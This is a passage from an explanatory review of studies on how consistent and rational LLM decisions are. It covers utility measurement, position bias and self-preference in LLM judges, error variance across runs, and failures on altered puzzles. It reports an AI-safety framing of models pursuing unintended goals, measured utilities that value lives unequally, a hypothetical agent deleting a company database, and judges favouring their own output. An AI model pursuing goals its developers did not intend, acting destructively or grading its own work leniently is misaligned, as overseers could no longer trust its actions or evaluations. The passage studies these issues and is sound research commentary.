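The same models did much better on beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers on all ten tasks, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on eight, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash on five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on only two.

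Bini and colleagues then estimated how a model's age and size change its answers within a family. The figures are in percentage points.

| | Rational, preferences | Human-like, preferences | Rational, beliefs | Human-like, beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer instead of older | −23.1 | +27.3 | +40.9 | −33.3 |
| Larger instead of smaller | −33.1 | +21.6 | +23.9 | −15.7 |

Newer and larger models were more rational about beliefs but less rational about preferences. The 21.6-point rise is the only change that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback makes the models' preferences more like people's.

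The pattern for preferences rests on thin evidence. Most models gave the same kind of answer nearly every time, so the 100 repetitions add little and the result depends on six tasks. The size comparison is also uncertain. The study treats GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, but OpenAI has not published its size, and GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on a standard knowledge test. The study's definition of "rational" is also stricter than the theory's. On the pair with gains and losses, a model that gambled both times counted as neither rational nor human-like, although its choices were consistent. Switching between the two problems does violate the theory, and three of the four larger models switched every time. The decision model Jev, by contrast, rarely switched on a similar problem.

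Two further experiments by Bini and colleagues used the six newer models that could read charts. In one, a model saw a chart of 40 values and forecast the next ones. The values followed the rule

next value = ρ × current value + random shock

where ρ measures how persistent the series is. If ρ is 0.2 and the current value is 50, the best forecast is 10. Someone who takes ρ to be 0.6 will forecast 30. People tend to overrate persistence, and so did the three smaller models. The larger ones were close to the truth one step ahead but overrated persistence five steps ahead. Describing the rule to them made their one-step forecasts worse, although the same information doesn't affect people's forecasts.

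In the other experiment, the models looked at 1,000 share-price charts and decided how much to invest in each share. People invest more in a share when its eye-catching returns are good. The larger models came closer to this pattern than the smaller ones, but by the main measure only Claude 3 Opus invested more in such shares. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro invested slightly less in them.

The researchers also tried to correct the biases with instructions. Asking a model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preferences and 3.3 points on beliefs. Asking it to think of itself as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share by 3.9 points on preferences. These changes are modest given how often the larger models gave human-like answers.

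More detailed instructions did not work better. On the three tasks based on prospect theory, Bini and colleagues added a four-step recipe for calculating expected utility, but it had no reliable effect beyond that of the short instruction. When they instead added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told the model to avoid those mistakes, the share of rational answers fell by about 29 percentage points. They attribute this to information overload. The summary may also have served as a script for the model to follow, as the word "conformity" may have done in Bose's experiment.

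### Whether one ranking fits a model's choices

The preference tasks in that study were designed to expose inconsistency. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a broader sample and reached a more favourable result. They described 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 LLMs which of two they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

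They then looked for a single set of utilities that would predict the choices. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with a variance σ², and

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below the value in brackets. If the average is 1 for A and 0 for the other option, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose A 84% of the time.

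This formula predicted the choices better as models grew. Cycles also became rarer, occurring in less than 1% of sets of three outcomes for the largest LLMs, compared with 25% if choices were random. Larger models had firmer preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign of completeness. They also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time.

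This doesn't contradict the switch on the pair with gains and losses. A model can value gambles correctly under one description and still give a different answer when the same money appears as a loss. The two studies also agree on hyperbolic discounting. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or another sum after one to 60 months, and a hyperbolic formula fitted GPT-4o's choices closely:

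value now = amount / (1 + k × months of delay)

Hyperbolic discounting makes people change their minds as time passes. If k is 0.1 per month, $1,050 in a month is worth $955 now, so a person prefers $1,000 today. But $1,000 in 12 months is worth $454.50 now and $1,050 in 13 months is worth $456.50, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum. When the 12 months are up, they take the $1,000. Larger models had more consistent preferences between outcomes, but the hyperbolic formula also fitted them better, so they shared this human inconsistency over time.

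In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) examined whether random noise can explain the choices that a single ranking fails to predict. They asked seven models with public weights to compare every pair of items within each of four 50-item sets. The models chose which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life.

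Their test relies on strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. On a single scale, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so A should beat C at least as easily as B does:

P(A over C) ≥ the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C)

The rule applies when both probabilities on the right are at least 50%. Here the model should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, it falls 20 points short, even though it still usually chooses A and its preferences don't form a cycle. If it chooses A over C only 40% of the time, its preferences also form a cycle.

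Chawla and colleagues averaged the shortfalls over all sets of three items and compared the result with the average for choices simulated from one noisy ranking. The real shortfalls were larger in nearly every case, and they remained when the wording and order of the options were fixed. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete.

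The researchers conclude that no single ranking with random noise can explain such choices. This is true if the noise is the same for every option, as they assume in their test. Mazeika and colleagues, however, let each option have its own variance. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 8, 0.1 and 0.1. By their formula, A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 99% of the time and A beats C only 76% of the time. With equal noise, A would beat C at least as often as B does, so this is a shortfall of 23 points. Such a shortfall therefore doesn't refute the account given by Mazeika and colleagues. A real cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, would refute it, because in their formula the option with the higher average always wins more than half the time.

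As an alternative, Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose it uses each of these three a third of the time:

| Ranking | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in elections, where voters with consistent preferences can produce inconsistent majority preferences.

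In most cases, a mixture of up to five rankings predicted choices between new pairs at least as well as a single ranking. The mixture improved predictions most for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. On the dilemmas, one ranking, which favored children and pregnant women, was enough for Google's Gemma 4 31B, whereas about three were necessary for the similarly sized Qwen 3.6 35B.

Several rankings do not necessarily mean several sets of values, because models also gave several rankings on questions of fact. For example, Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but the main ranking for DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it 41st among the 50 cities and two others placed it third, which looks like confusion about Denver. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors shared between related comparisons could produce the same patterns, and that nobody has yet checked the rankings against what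 happens inside the models.

Mazeika and colleagues measure how many of a model's choices one ranking predicts, while Chawla and colleagues test whether the remaining errors are random. One ranking can predict more than 90% of a model's choices even when the rest follow a pattern. That pattern can determine the answer someone gets when they ask a model about a single dilemma.

### Identical and irrelevant options

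Buchanan and Foster tested a narrower kind of choice, between investment portfolios described only by their expected return and risk. They gave 12 models hundreds of these choices and allowed only a single letter as the answer, which the models gave without reasoning first.

All 12 always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. Their rankings of three portfolios were also mostly transitive. Two other tests went worse. In the first, options A and B were the same portfolio, so a model should give each a probability of 50%. The score is

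symmetry = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

and a model that chooses A 90% of the time gets 0.2. In the second test, the researchers added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. The odds between the original two should not change, and a score of 1 means that they did not.

| Model | Transitivity | Symmetry between identical options | Stability when a worse option is added |
|---|---|---|---|
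| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

Most models almost always chose the same letter when the portfolios were identical, which shows a position bias. This bias is harmless when the options are the same, but it can decide the choice when they are nearly the same. Buchanan and Foster presented each choice in both orders and averaged out the effect of position before they checked for cycles, so their transitivity scores don't reflect the position bias that affects a user who asks only once.

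Gemma 4's stability score of 0.122 corresponds to odds that change by a factor of about 15. The portfolio test is based on a condition economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This differs from the independence condition of expected utility, which concerns gambles that share an outcome. A model can fail the portfolio test and still rank the original two options in the same order, with more or less confidence. According to Buchanan and Foster, this instability is visible in a model's choices only when the model is close to indifferent.

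### Preferences that do not motivate

A consistent ranking would matter more for safety if the model acted on it. Some of the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues measured were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether such preferences affect how well a model works.

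The researchers first measured the preferences of seven models over religions, animal species, countries and policies. In the first three groups, each outcome was a number of lives saved. A single ranking per model and group predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three LLM judges compared the two texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

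The table shows how often the judges preferred the first version named, leaving out ties. A result of 50% means no difference.

| Comparison | Share of wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Added plea to make an effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
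| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The promised outcome made no reliable difference to the quality of the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not produce better work than a prompt with nothing at stake. The plea for effort improved the work in 25 of the combinations, so the models were able to write better and the judges were able to notice. The result was the same when the researchers let the models reason, which they tried only on essays.

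Promised harmful outcomes did lower the quality of the work, so a promised consequence can affect what a model writes. Zhou and Ackerman chose these outcomes because developers had probably trained the models against them, rather than taking them from the models' own rankings. The drop may therefore reflect a learned reluctance to help with harm, and it does not show that a model works harder for outcomes it ranks higher.

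The result also fits with the burning museum case. A ranking can predict which painting a model names because naming a painting, unlike writing a better essay to bring about an outcome, is another choice between outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the strongest models of the time, and essay quality is a poor guide to what an agent would do if it could bring about an outcome directly.

### A program with an explicit utility function

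Programs that maximise a utility function are much older than LLMs, and they meet the theory's conditions by design. Suppose a program's utility is the square root of the money it ends up with. On Kahneman and Tversky's pair, it calculates

certain option: √1,500 = 38.7

gamble: ½ × √1,000 + ½ × √2,000 = 38.2

A system that maximizes a utility function U takes the certain option in both questions, because the numbers are the same in both. Its preferences cannot form a cycle either, since if U(A) is greater than U(B) and U(B) is greater than U(C), U(A) must be greater than U(C). Identical options get identical utilities, and the order of the options can matter only for breaking ties. These properties follow from the arithmetic, so no experiment is needed to establish them.

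A program's choices depend on how a person enters the problem. If a programmer enters gains and losses instead of totals, and uses a function that values them the way prospect theory does, the program will switch its choices just as people do.

A consistent program can also pursue the wrong thing. Mazeika and colleagues recall a classic example, in which an AI told to make dinner finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat. The flaw can be less obvious in a formula. Buchanan and Foster summarise a model's attitude to risk with a standard function from finance:

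utility = expected return − β × (expected return² + risk²)

Return and risk are in per cent, with risk measured as a standard deviation, and a higher β means more caution. With β at 0.011, a guaranteed return of 45% has a utility of 22.7 and a guaranteed return of 60% has a utility of 20.4, so a program that maximises this function would always choose the lower return. The formula gives sensible results for the returns the researchers used, which range from 2% to 18%.

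Even there, the right β depends on the investor. One portfolio might have an expected return of 6% and a risk of 10%, and another a return of 12% and a risk of 35%. The second scores higher, 7.9 to 5.6, when β is 0.003, the estimate for Qwen 3. The first scores higher, 4.5 to −3.1, when β is 0.011, the estimate for Mistral's Ministral 3. Both models are fairly consistent, yet they would give the same client opposite advice. A programmer has to choose β and can look it up later, whereas a user who asks an LLM gets a value they did not choose and cannot see.

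Developers can also set an LLM's level of risk aversion. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two targets, a β of 0.0001, which is almost indifferent to risk, and a more cautious 0.0045. The model's choices closely matched the targets. The researchers caution that an attitude to risk measured on portfolios may not hold for other kinds of decision.

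## How answers change with option order, authorship and repetition

Position bias is the tendency to favour an option because of its place in the prompt. In Buchanan and Foster's test, it determined most LLMs' choices between identical portfolios. It matters most when an LLM grades the work of other LLMs. Developers use these LLM judges to rank models and to choose between responses for further training, so position bias can change which model appears better and what the next model learns.

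### Swapping the options

A single verdict cannot reveal position bias, because the option in the favoured place may also be the better one. Researchers therefore put the same two options to the judge in both orders. Suppose a judge compares summaries of 100 articles by two models, X and Y:

| Winner when X comes first | Winner when Y comes first | Articles | What the two verdicts have in common |
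|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 40 | Both favour X |
| Y | Y | 25 | Both favour Y |
| X | Y | 5 | Both favour the first summary |
| Y | X | 30 | Both favour the second summary |

The judge's verdict changes with the order for 35 of the 100 articles, a flip rate of 35%. Someone who always showed X first would report that X lost to Y, winning 45% of the comparisons. Someone who always showed Y first would report that X won 70%. Averaging the two orders gives 57.5%, which is fairer to both models but still leaves 35 articles without a usable verdict.

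Noise can also make verdicts flip. A judge that tossed a coin would contradict itself on half of the articles, but it would favour the first summary about as often as the second. The evidence of bias in the example is the imbalance between 5 and 30. A common measure captures it by counting wins over both orders:

position bias = |share of wins for the first option − 0.5|

In the example, the first summary wins 75 of the 200 comparisons, so the score is 0.125. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in this measure, so a judge that favoured the first summary on 15 articles and the second on another 15 would score 0, even though its verdict on 30 articles depended on the order.

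Some small models change their verdicts more often than random choices would. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of 1,120 pairs, compared with 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Random choices would be inconsistent on 50% of pairs, or 67% if a tie were a third possible answer.

### How biased recent judges are

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges in March and April 2026. It measured position bias on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers. A position bias score of 0.1 means that one position won 60% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

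| Judge | Position bias |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.015 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 |

The strongest models tend to have low bias scores, but a newer or larger model is not always less biased. GPT-5.4 did worse than both the older GPT-4o and its smaller version. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning, so the scores may not hold for models that reason before they judge.

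They also measured flip rates for 16 of the judges. The median rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 items that have objectively correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, but Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on the harder set.

A model can show little position bias on one task and a strong bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.041 for position bias on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that the model was strongly biased when comparing summaries. Its verdict changed on 908 pairs when the summaries were swapped. In 794 of these pairs it favoured the summary shown second both times, and in one it favoured the summary shown first both times.

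The direction of the bias can also change. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini favoured the summary shown second both times on 273 pairs and the one shown first both times on 27. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it preferred the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions.

### Why order matters

The layout of the prompt may be part of the explanation. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 Guardian science articles and four judges compare the summaries in both orders.

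The longer summary initially won 74% of the decided comparisons. To reduce the effect of length, the researchers had the models rewrite their summaries until each was about a tenth as long as its article, and the longer summary then won 57%. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdict on MT-Bench, so the preference for longer text seems to depend on the task or the instructions.

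With length controlled and the judges required to name a winner, the flip rate ranged from 24% for gpt-oss-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The prompts put the article either before or after the summaries. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the flips mostly favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the second summary 3.6 times as often as the first when the article came last, and the first summary 52 times as often as the second when the article came first.

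Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't distinguish two summaries by quality. The summaries in each pair were close to paraphrases of each other, and the judges could not call a tie. But the pairs that produced flips were hardly more alike than the others, with an average similarity of 0.876 against 0.868 on a scale where 1 means identical. The researchers conclude that nearly all the pairs were hard to tell apart.

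Letting the judges answer "equal" and making them reflect on each criterion before choosing cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. The judges became more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, since a judge that always answered "equal" would also give the same answer in both orders.

The fallback explanation doesn't fit every case. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared a sound research design with a version containing a planted flaw, so one option was clearly better. They often chose the sound design in one order but not in the other. For these cases, another LLM checked the reasons the model gave when it chose correctly. Opus 4.6 had identified the flaw in 92.0% of them and Haiku 4.5 in 75.7%, so the models could usually find the flaw, but whether they did depended on the order. Jev's order-dependent answers to some conjunction problems also suggest that order does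 more than break ties.

### A model's preference for its own output

An LLM judge may also favour a text because of who wrote it. A 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, cited by Zarei and colleagues, found that LLM judges recognise and favour their own writing. A judge may not need to recognise its own writing to favour it, because the same training shaped both how it writes and what it rates as good writing. Removing writers' names from the prompt therefore might not remove the preference.

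A model that often picks its own text is not necessarily biased, since its text may be better. To separate the two, researchers can compare its verdicts with those of independent judges on the same texts:

own-output preference = share of wins the model gives its own text − share of wins independent judges give that text

If a model picks its own summaries 70% of the time and independent judges pick them 60% of the time, only the difference of 10 percentage points suggests a preference for its own work. Both figures should come from showing each pair of summaries in each order. Otherwise, a model could seem to favour its own text just because that text appeared in the position it favours.

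Zarei and colleagues made this kind of comparison with gpt-oss-120b, which both wrote and judged summaries. Overall, it did not favour its own summaries more than the other three judges did. But two of those judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, also come from OpenAI, so the comparison would not reveal any writing preferences that OpenAI's models share.

Human graders avoid that problem. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standards it expects of human work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) describes a later round in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, for which Epoch tested those two models and four others in November. None met the standard for employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work.

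If the human work was better, quality can't explain that preference, but something other than authorship might. Hong also found that the models struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks, so they may not have recognized better human work. The models might also prefer AI-written text in general. Researchers could test this by having each model compare its own work with equally good work by another model. A preference for its own work would be better evidence that authorship matters.

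### Errors that change when the question is repeated

Swapping options or authors changes the prompt, but LLMs are also noisy when the prompt stays the same. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of the error varies. They call this share error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error, where error = bias² + variance

The totals run over all the questions in a test. The measure is easiest to follow for a single question with two options and a model that answers correctly 6 times in 10. Write a right answer as (1, 0) and a wrong one as (0, 1). The model's average answer is then (0.6, 0.4), and

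bias² = (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32

variance = 0.6 × [(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)²] + 0.4 × [(0 − 0.6)² + (1 − 0.4)²] = 0.48

error-incoherence = 0.48 / (0.32 + 0.48) = 0.6

With two options, the result has a simple meaning. It is the chance that a model which has just given a wrong answer will give the right one when someone asks again. Three imaginary models show how it differs from accuracy:

| Behaviour on ten two-option questions | Accuracy | Average error | Error-incoherence |
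|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time on each question | 60% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Always right on six questions, always wrong on four | 60% | 0.80 | 0 |
| Right 99% of the time on each question | 99% | 0.02 | 0.99 |

The first two models are equally accurate, but asking again helps only with the first. The third is by far the best and has the highest error-incoherence.

### What longer reasoning and larger models change

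Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They used tasks that included difficult science questions, general knowledge, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a measure based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of squared error, but both gave the same overall pattern.

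Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared short and long answers to the same question. The longer answers had much higher error-incoherence, although their accuracy was similar. Question difficulty therefore can't fully explain the pattern, but the comparison doesn't prove that extra reasoning causes the variation, because a model may reason for longer when it is already confused.

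A larger reasoning budget had a different effect from reasoning that happened to run long. It improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers think a larger budget may help a model go back and correct its mistakes.

Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. In the worked example, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.12 but leave the squared bias at 0.32, so error-incoherence would fall to 0.27. Averaging is of little use to an agent that sends emails or deletes files, because it can't take these actions several times and average the results.

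Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard general-knowledge questions. On easy questions, their remaining errors also became more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Bias shrank at a similar rate for all groups of questions, but variance shrank much more slowly for the hard ones.

The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they improved more at heading towards the right point than at reaching it reliably.

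### Intelligence and coherence in people's eyes

Hägele and colleagues also report a 2023 survey by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's co-authors. Four of its 15 participants listed AI models, people, other living things and human organisations, 60 in all. Five others ranked the whole list by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked it by coherence. In every category, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

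Survey participants judged how well a single, consistent set of goals explains an entity's behaviour, whereas the experiments measured whether an entity repeats its errors. A simple animal may seem coherent because people can easily explain the few things it does. A large company pursues many aims at once, so it may seem incoherent even if it pursues each one well. The survey also had few participants, and they agreed much less about coherence than about intelligence.

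### Does a high share of variance make a model safer?

Hägele and colleagues designed their measure with safety in mind. A model pursuing a goal its developers did not intend would consistently err in the same direction. If errors mostly vary, they argue, future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

One critic replied with the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is almost 1, but its total error is tiny, and the critic asked why this score should reassure anyone about the model's goals. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

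One of the researchers answered that the model in the example would indeed be safer, because any wrong goal it pursued would change from run to run. Hägele and colleagues also revised their blog post to explain that they care about what errors look like rather than how often they occur. The reply is convincing for harms that require a model to pursue the same goal across many runs, but less reassuring for harms that take only one run, such as an agent deleting a company's database.

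The critic also argued that the paper overstated the effect of size, since error-incoherence stayed the same or fell in most of the experiments that compared sizes. The researcher replied that this depends on how much weight each experiment gets. Both the paper and the blog post describe the effect of size as inconsistent, and the result for longer reasoning has much stronger support.

Models make more mistakes on harder tasks, but that does not make the result for longer reasoning obvious, because more mistakes do not by themselves raise the share of error that comes from variance. If the model in the worked example dropped from 60% to 55% accuracy, its error-incoherence would drop from 0.6 to 0.55.

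### Systems that always give the same answer

Most earlier algorithms, such as credit-scoring formulas, give the same output every time they get the same input. In an interview for Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*, Daniel Kahneman called this freedom from noise the main advantage of rules and algorithms over people.

In May 2023, Daniel Kahneman told the Greek newspaper Kathimerini that older algorithms always gave the same answer to the same question, whereas ChatGPT does not give exactly the same answer twice. He still considered ChatGPT much less noisy than human judgement, as Nič (2026) recounts in *Kahneman a chatbot*.

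Whether he was right depends partly on which kind of noise one compares. Kahneman defined noise as "unwanted variability in judgments that should be identical", according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Try to Design an Approach to Making a Judgment*. One example was different judges giving very different sentences for the same crime. A chatbot that changes its answer is more like one judge who changes his mind from day to day. If every court consulted the same chatbot, judges' sentences could differ less from one another, even if the chatbot's answers varied a little, but any bias in the chatbot would affect every court.

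A judge can be repeatable and still biased. One that always chose the first option, for example, would be perfectly repeatable but useless. When Norman and colleagues repeated the same comparisons at a temperature of zero, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, scoring 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the strongest position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for repeatability and had the second-strongest position bias.

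A fixed formula has an error-incoherence of 0 because all of its errors are systematic. If it is right in 60% of cases, running it again will never raise that figure. Repetition can help an LLM that is right 60% of the time on each two-option question, because the majority of five independent answers would be right 68% of the time.

A lender's formula gives an applicant the same score every day, but a formula based on another year's loans might give a different one. Scoring the applicant repeatedly wouldn't reveal this variation. Hägele and colleagues point out that statisticians traditionally measure variance by retraining a model with different data or a different random start.

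Summary grading offers a more direct comparison with LLM judges. Before LLMs became the usual graders, researchers often used ROUGE, a formula that counts how many words a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE scores each summary separately, so it has no position bias, and it gives the same score every time. But it does not measure meaning. If the reference is "The drug cut deaths by half", the summary "Mortality fell 50% among treated patients" is correct but shares no words with it. "The drug cut deaths by a tenth" is wrong but contains five of the reference's six words, so a simple word count always scores it higher.

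## Reasoning errors on altered puzzles and plans, compared with planners and other neural networks

When a question repeats most of a famous puzzle but changes a word that makes it trivial, an LLM may still give the famous solution. A formula that counts shared words can also miss the importance of the changed word.

### Rabbits that cannot breed

In 1202, the mathematician Fibonacci asked how many rabbits would descend from one newborn pair. A pair can't breed in its first month, and from then on it produces a new pair every month. No rabbits die. Every pair that was alive two months ago is now old enough to add a new pair, so

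pairs this month = pairs last month + pairs two months ago

The number of pairs runs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and reaches 144 in the twelfth month. If the first pair is permanently infertile, the number stays at one.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, gave LLMs a version of Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle in which the pair is permanently infertile. A model without extended reasoning correctly answered that the population stays constant. A reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and went back to Fibonacci's sequence. This restored the original puzzle, in which newborn rabbits are infertile for a month.

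Almost all of the altered question matches a puzzle that appears in the model's training data with the usual solution. To answer correctly, the model has to give the word "permanently" more weight than the rest of the question. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), describes the failure to do this as weak inhibitory control, the psychologists' term for the ability to suppress a habitual response. Some of the research it covers attributes the weakness to training on next-word prediction, which rewards completing common patterns.

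The model may also have some reason to suspect a misprint, since people do miscopy puzzles. Jang and colleagues accept that this suspicion isn't wrong in itself. But the model can still solve the puzzle as written and mention the possible misprint.

### From falling into traps to expecting them

Earlier LLMs made the opposite mistake. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that OpenAI's models gave more intuitive wrong answers like this as the models got larger, up to GPT-3, and that the errors largely vanished in ChatGPT.

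Three studies from 2025 tested whether models could also tell when a familiar puzzle no longer had a trap. For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 97 well-known puzzles and made each one trivial with a small edit. In one original puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The chameleons can never all become the same colour, but proving this takes some thought. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, leaving every chameleon on the island maroon.

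The researchers also rewrote 64 of the trivial puzzles with new stories but the same logic. In one rewrite, the chameleons became football fans who change teams. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | 97 famous puzzles | 97 trivial versions | 64 trivial versions | The same 64 with a new story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 75 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 55 | 66 |
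| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 67 | 73 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 50 | 59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 55 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 33 | 52 |

Every model did worse on the easy version than on the hard one. Giving the puzzles a new story raised the scores of all nine models tested on both wordings by 5 to 19 percentage points, so the familiar wording caused some of the errors. It didn't cause all of them, since o1 still missed 41% of the trivial puzzles in their new form. A correct answer could also rest on recalled reasoning. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 adapted the original impossibility proof, found that it no longer ruled out all the chameleons becoming one colour, and answered "yes" without using the simpler solution of pairing up the purple and yellow chameleons.

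In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. The best models were almost perfect on the originals. On the altered versions, o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

In both of these studies, o3 did much better than GPT-4o, but the two models differ in more than reasoning, so the gap may not be due to reasoning. Jang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing some models with reasoning switched on and off. They used 80 altered puzzles based on ten originals and sampled each one 16 times. Turning reasoning on lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 68% to 37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 73% to 53%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at 66%.

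Another LLM judged that Qwen3-32B recognized the altered conditions more often with reasoning (96% of the time) than without (84%), but then overrode them. Forcing the model to stop reasoning early raised its score on 34 altered competition mathematics problems from 30% to 51%, but lowered its score on the originals from 73% to 29%. The best of three hints worked better overall. It told the model to trust the question as written, and raised the score on the altered problems to 43% without lowering the score on the originals.

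### Riddles without a trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people. One of its 30 riddles is about a cowboy who rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is simply the next day. Nine models answered each original and altered riddle ten times, without extended reasoning. A hundred adults each answered six items.

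| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
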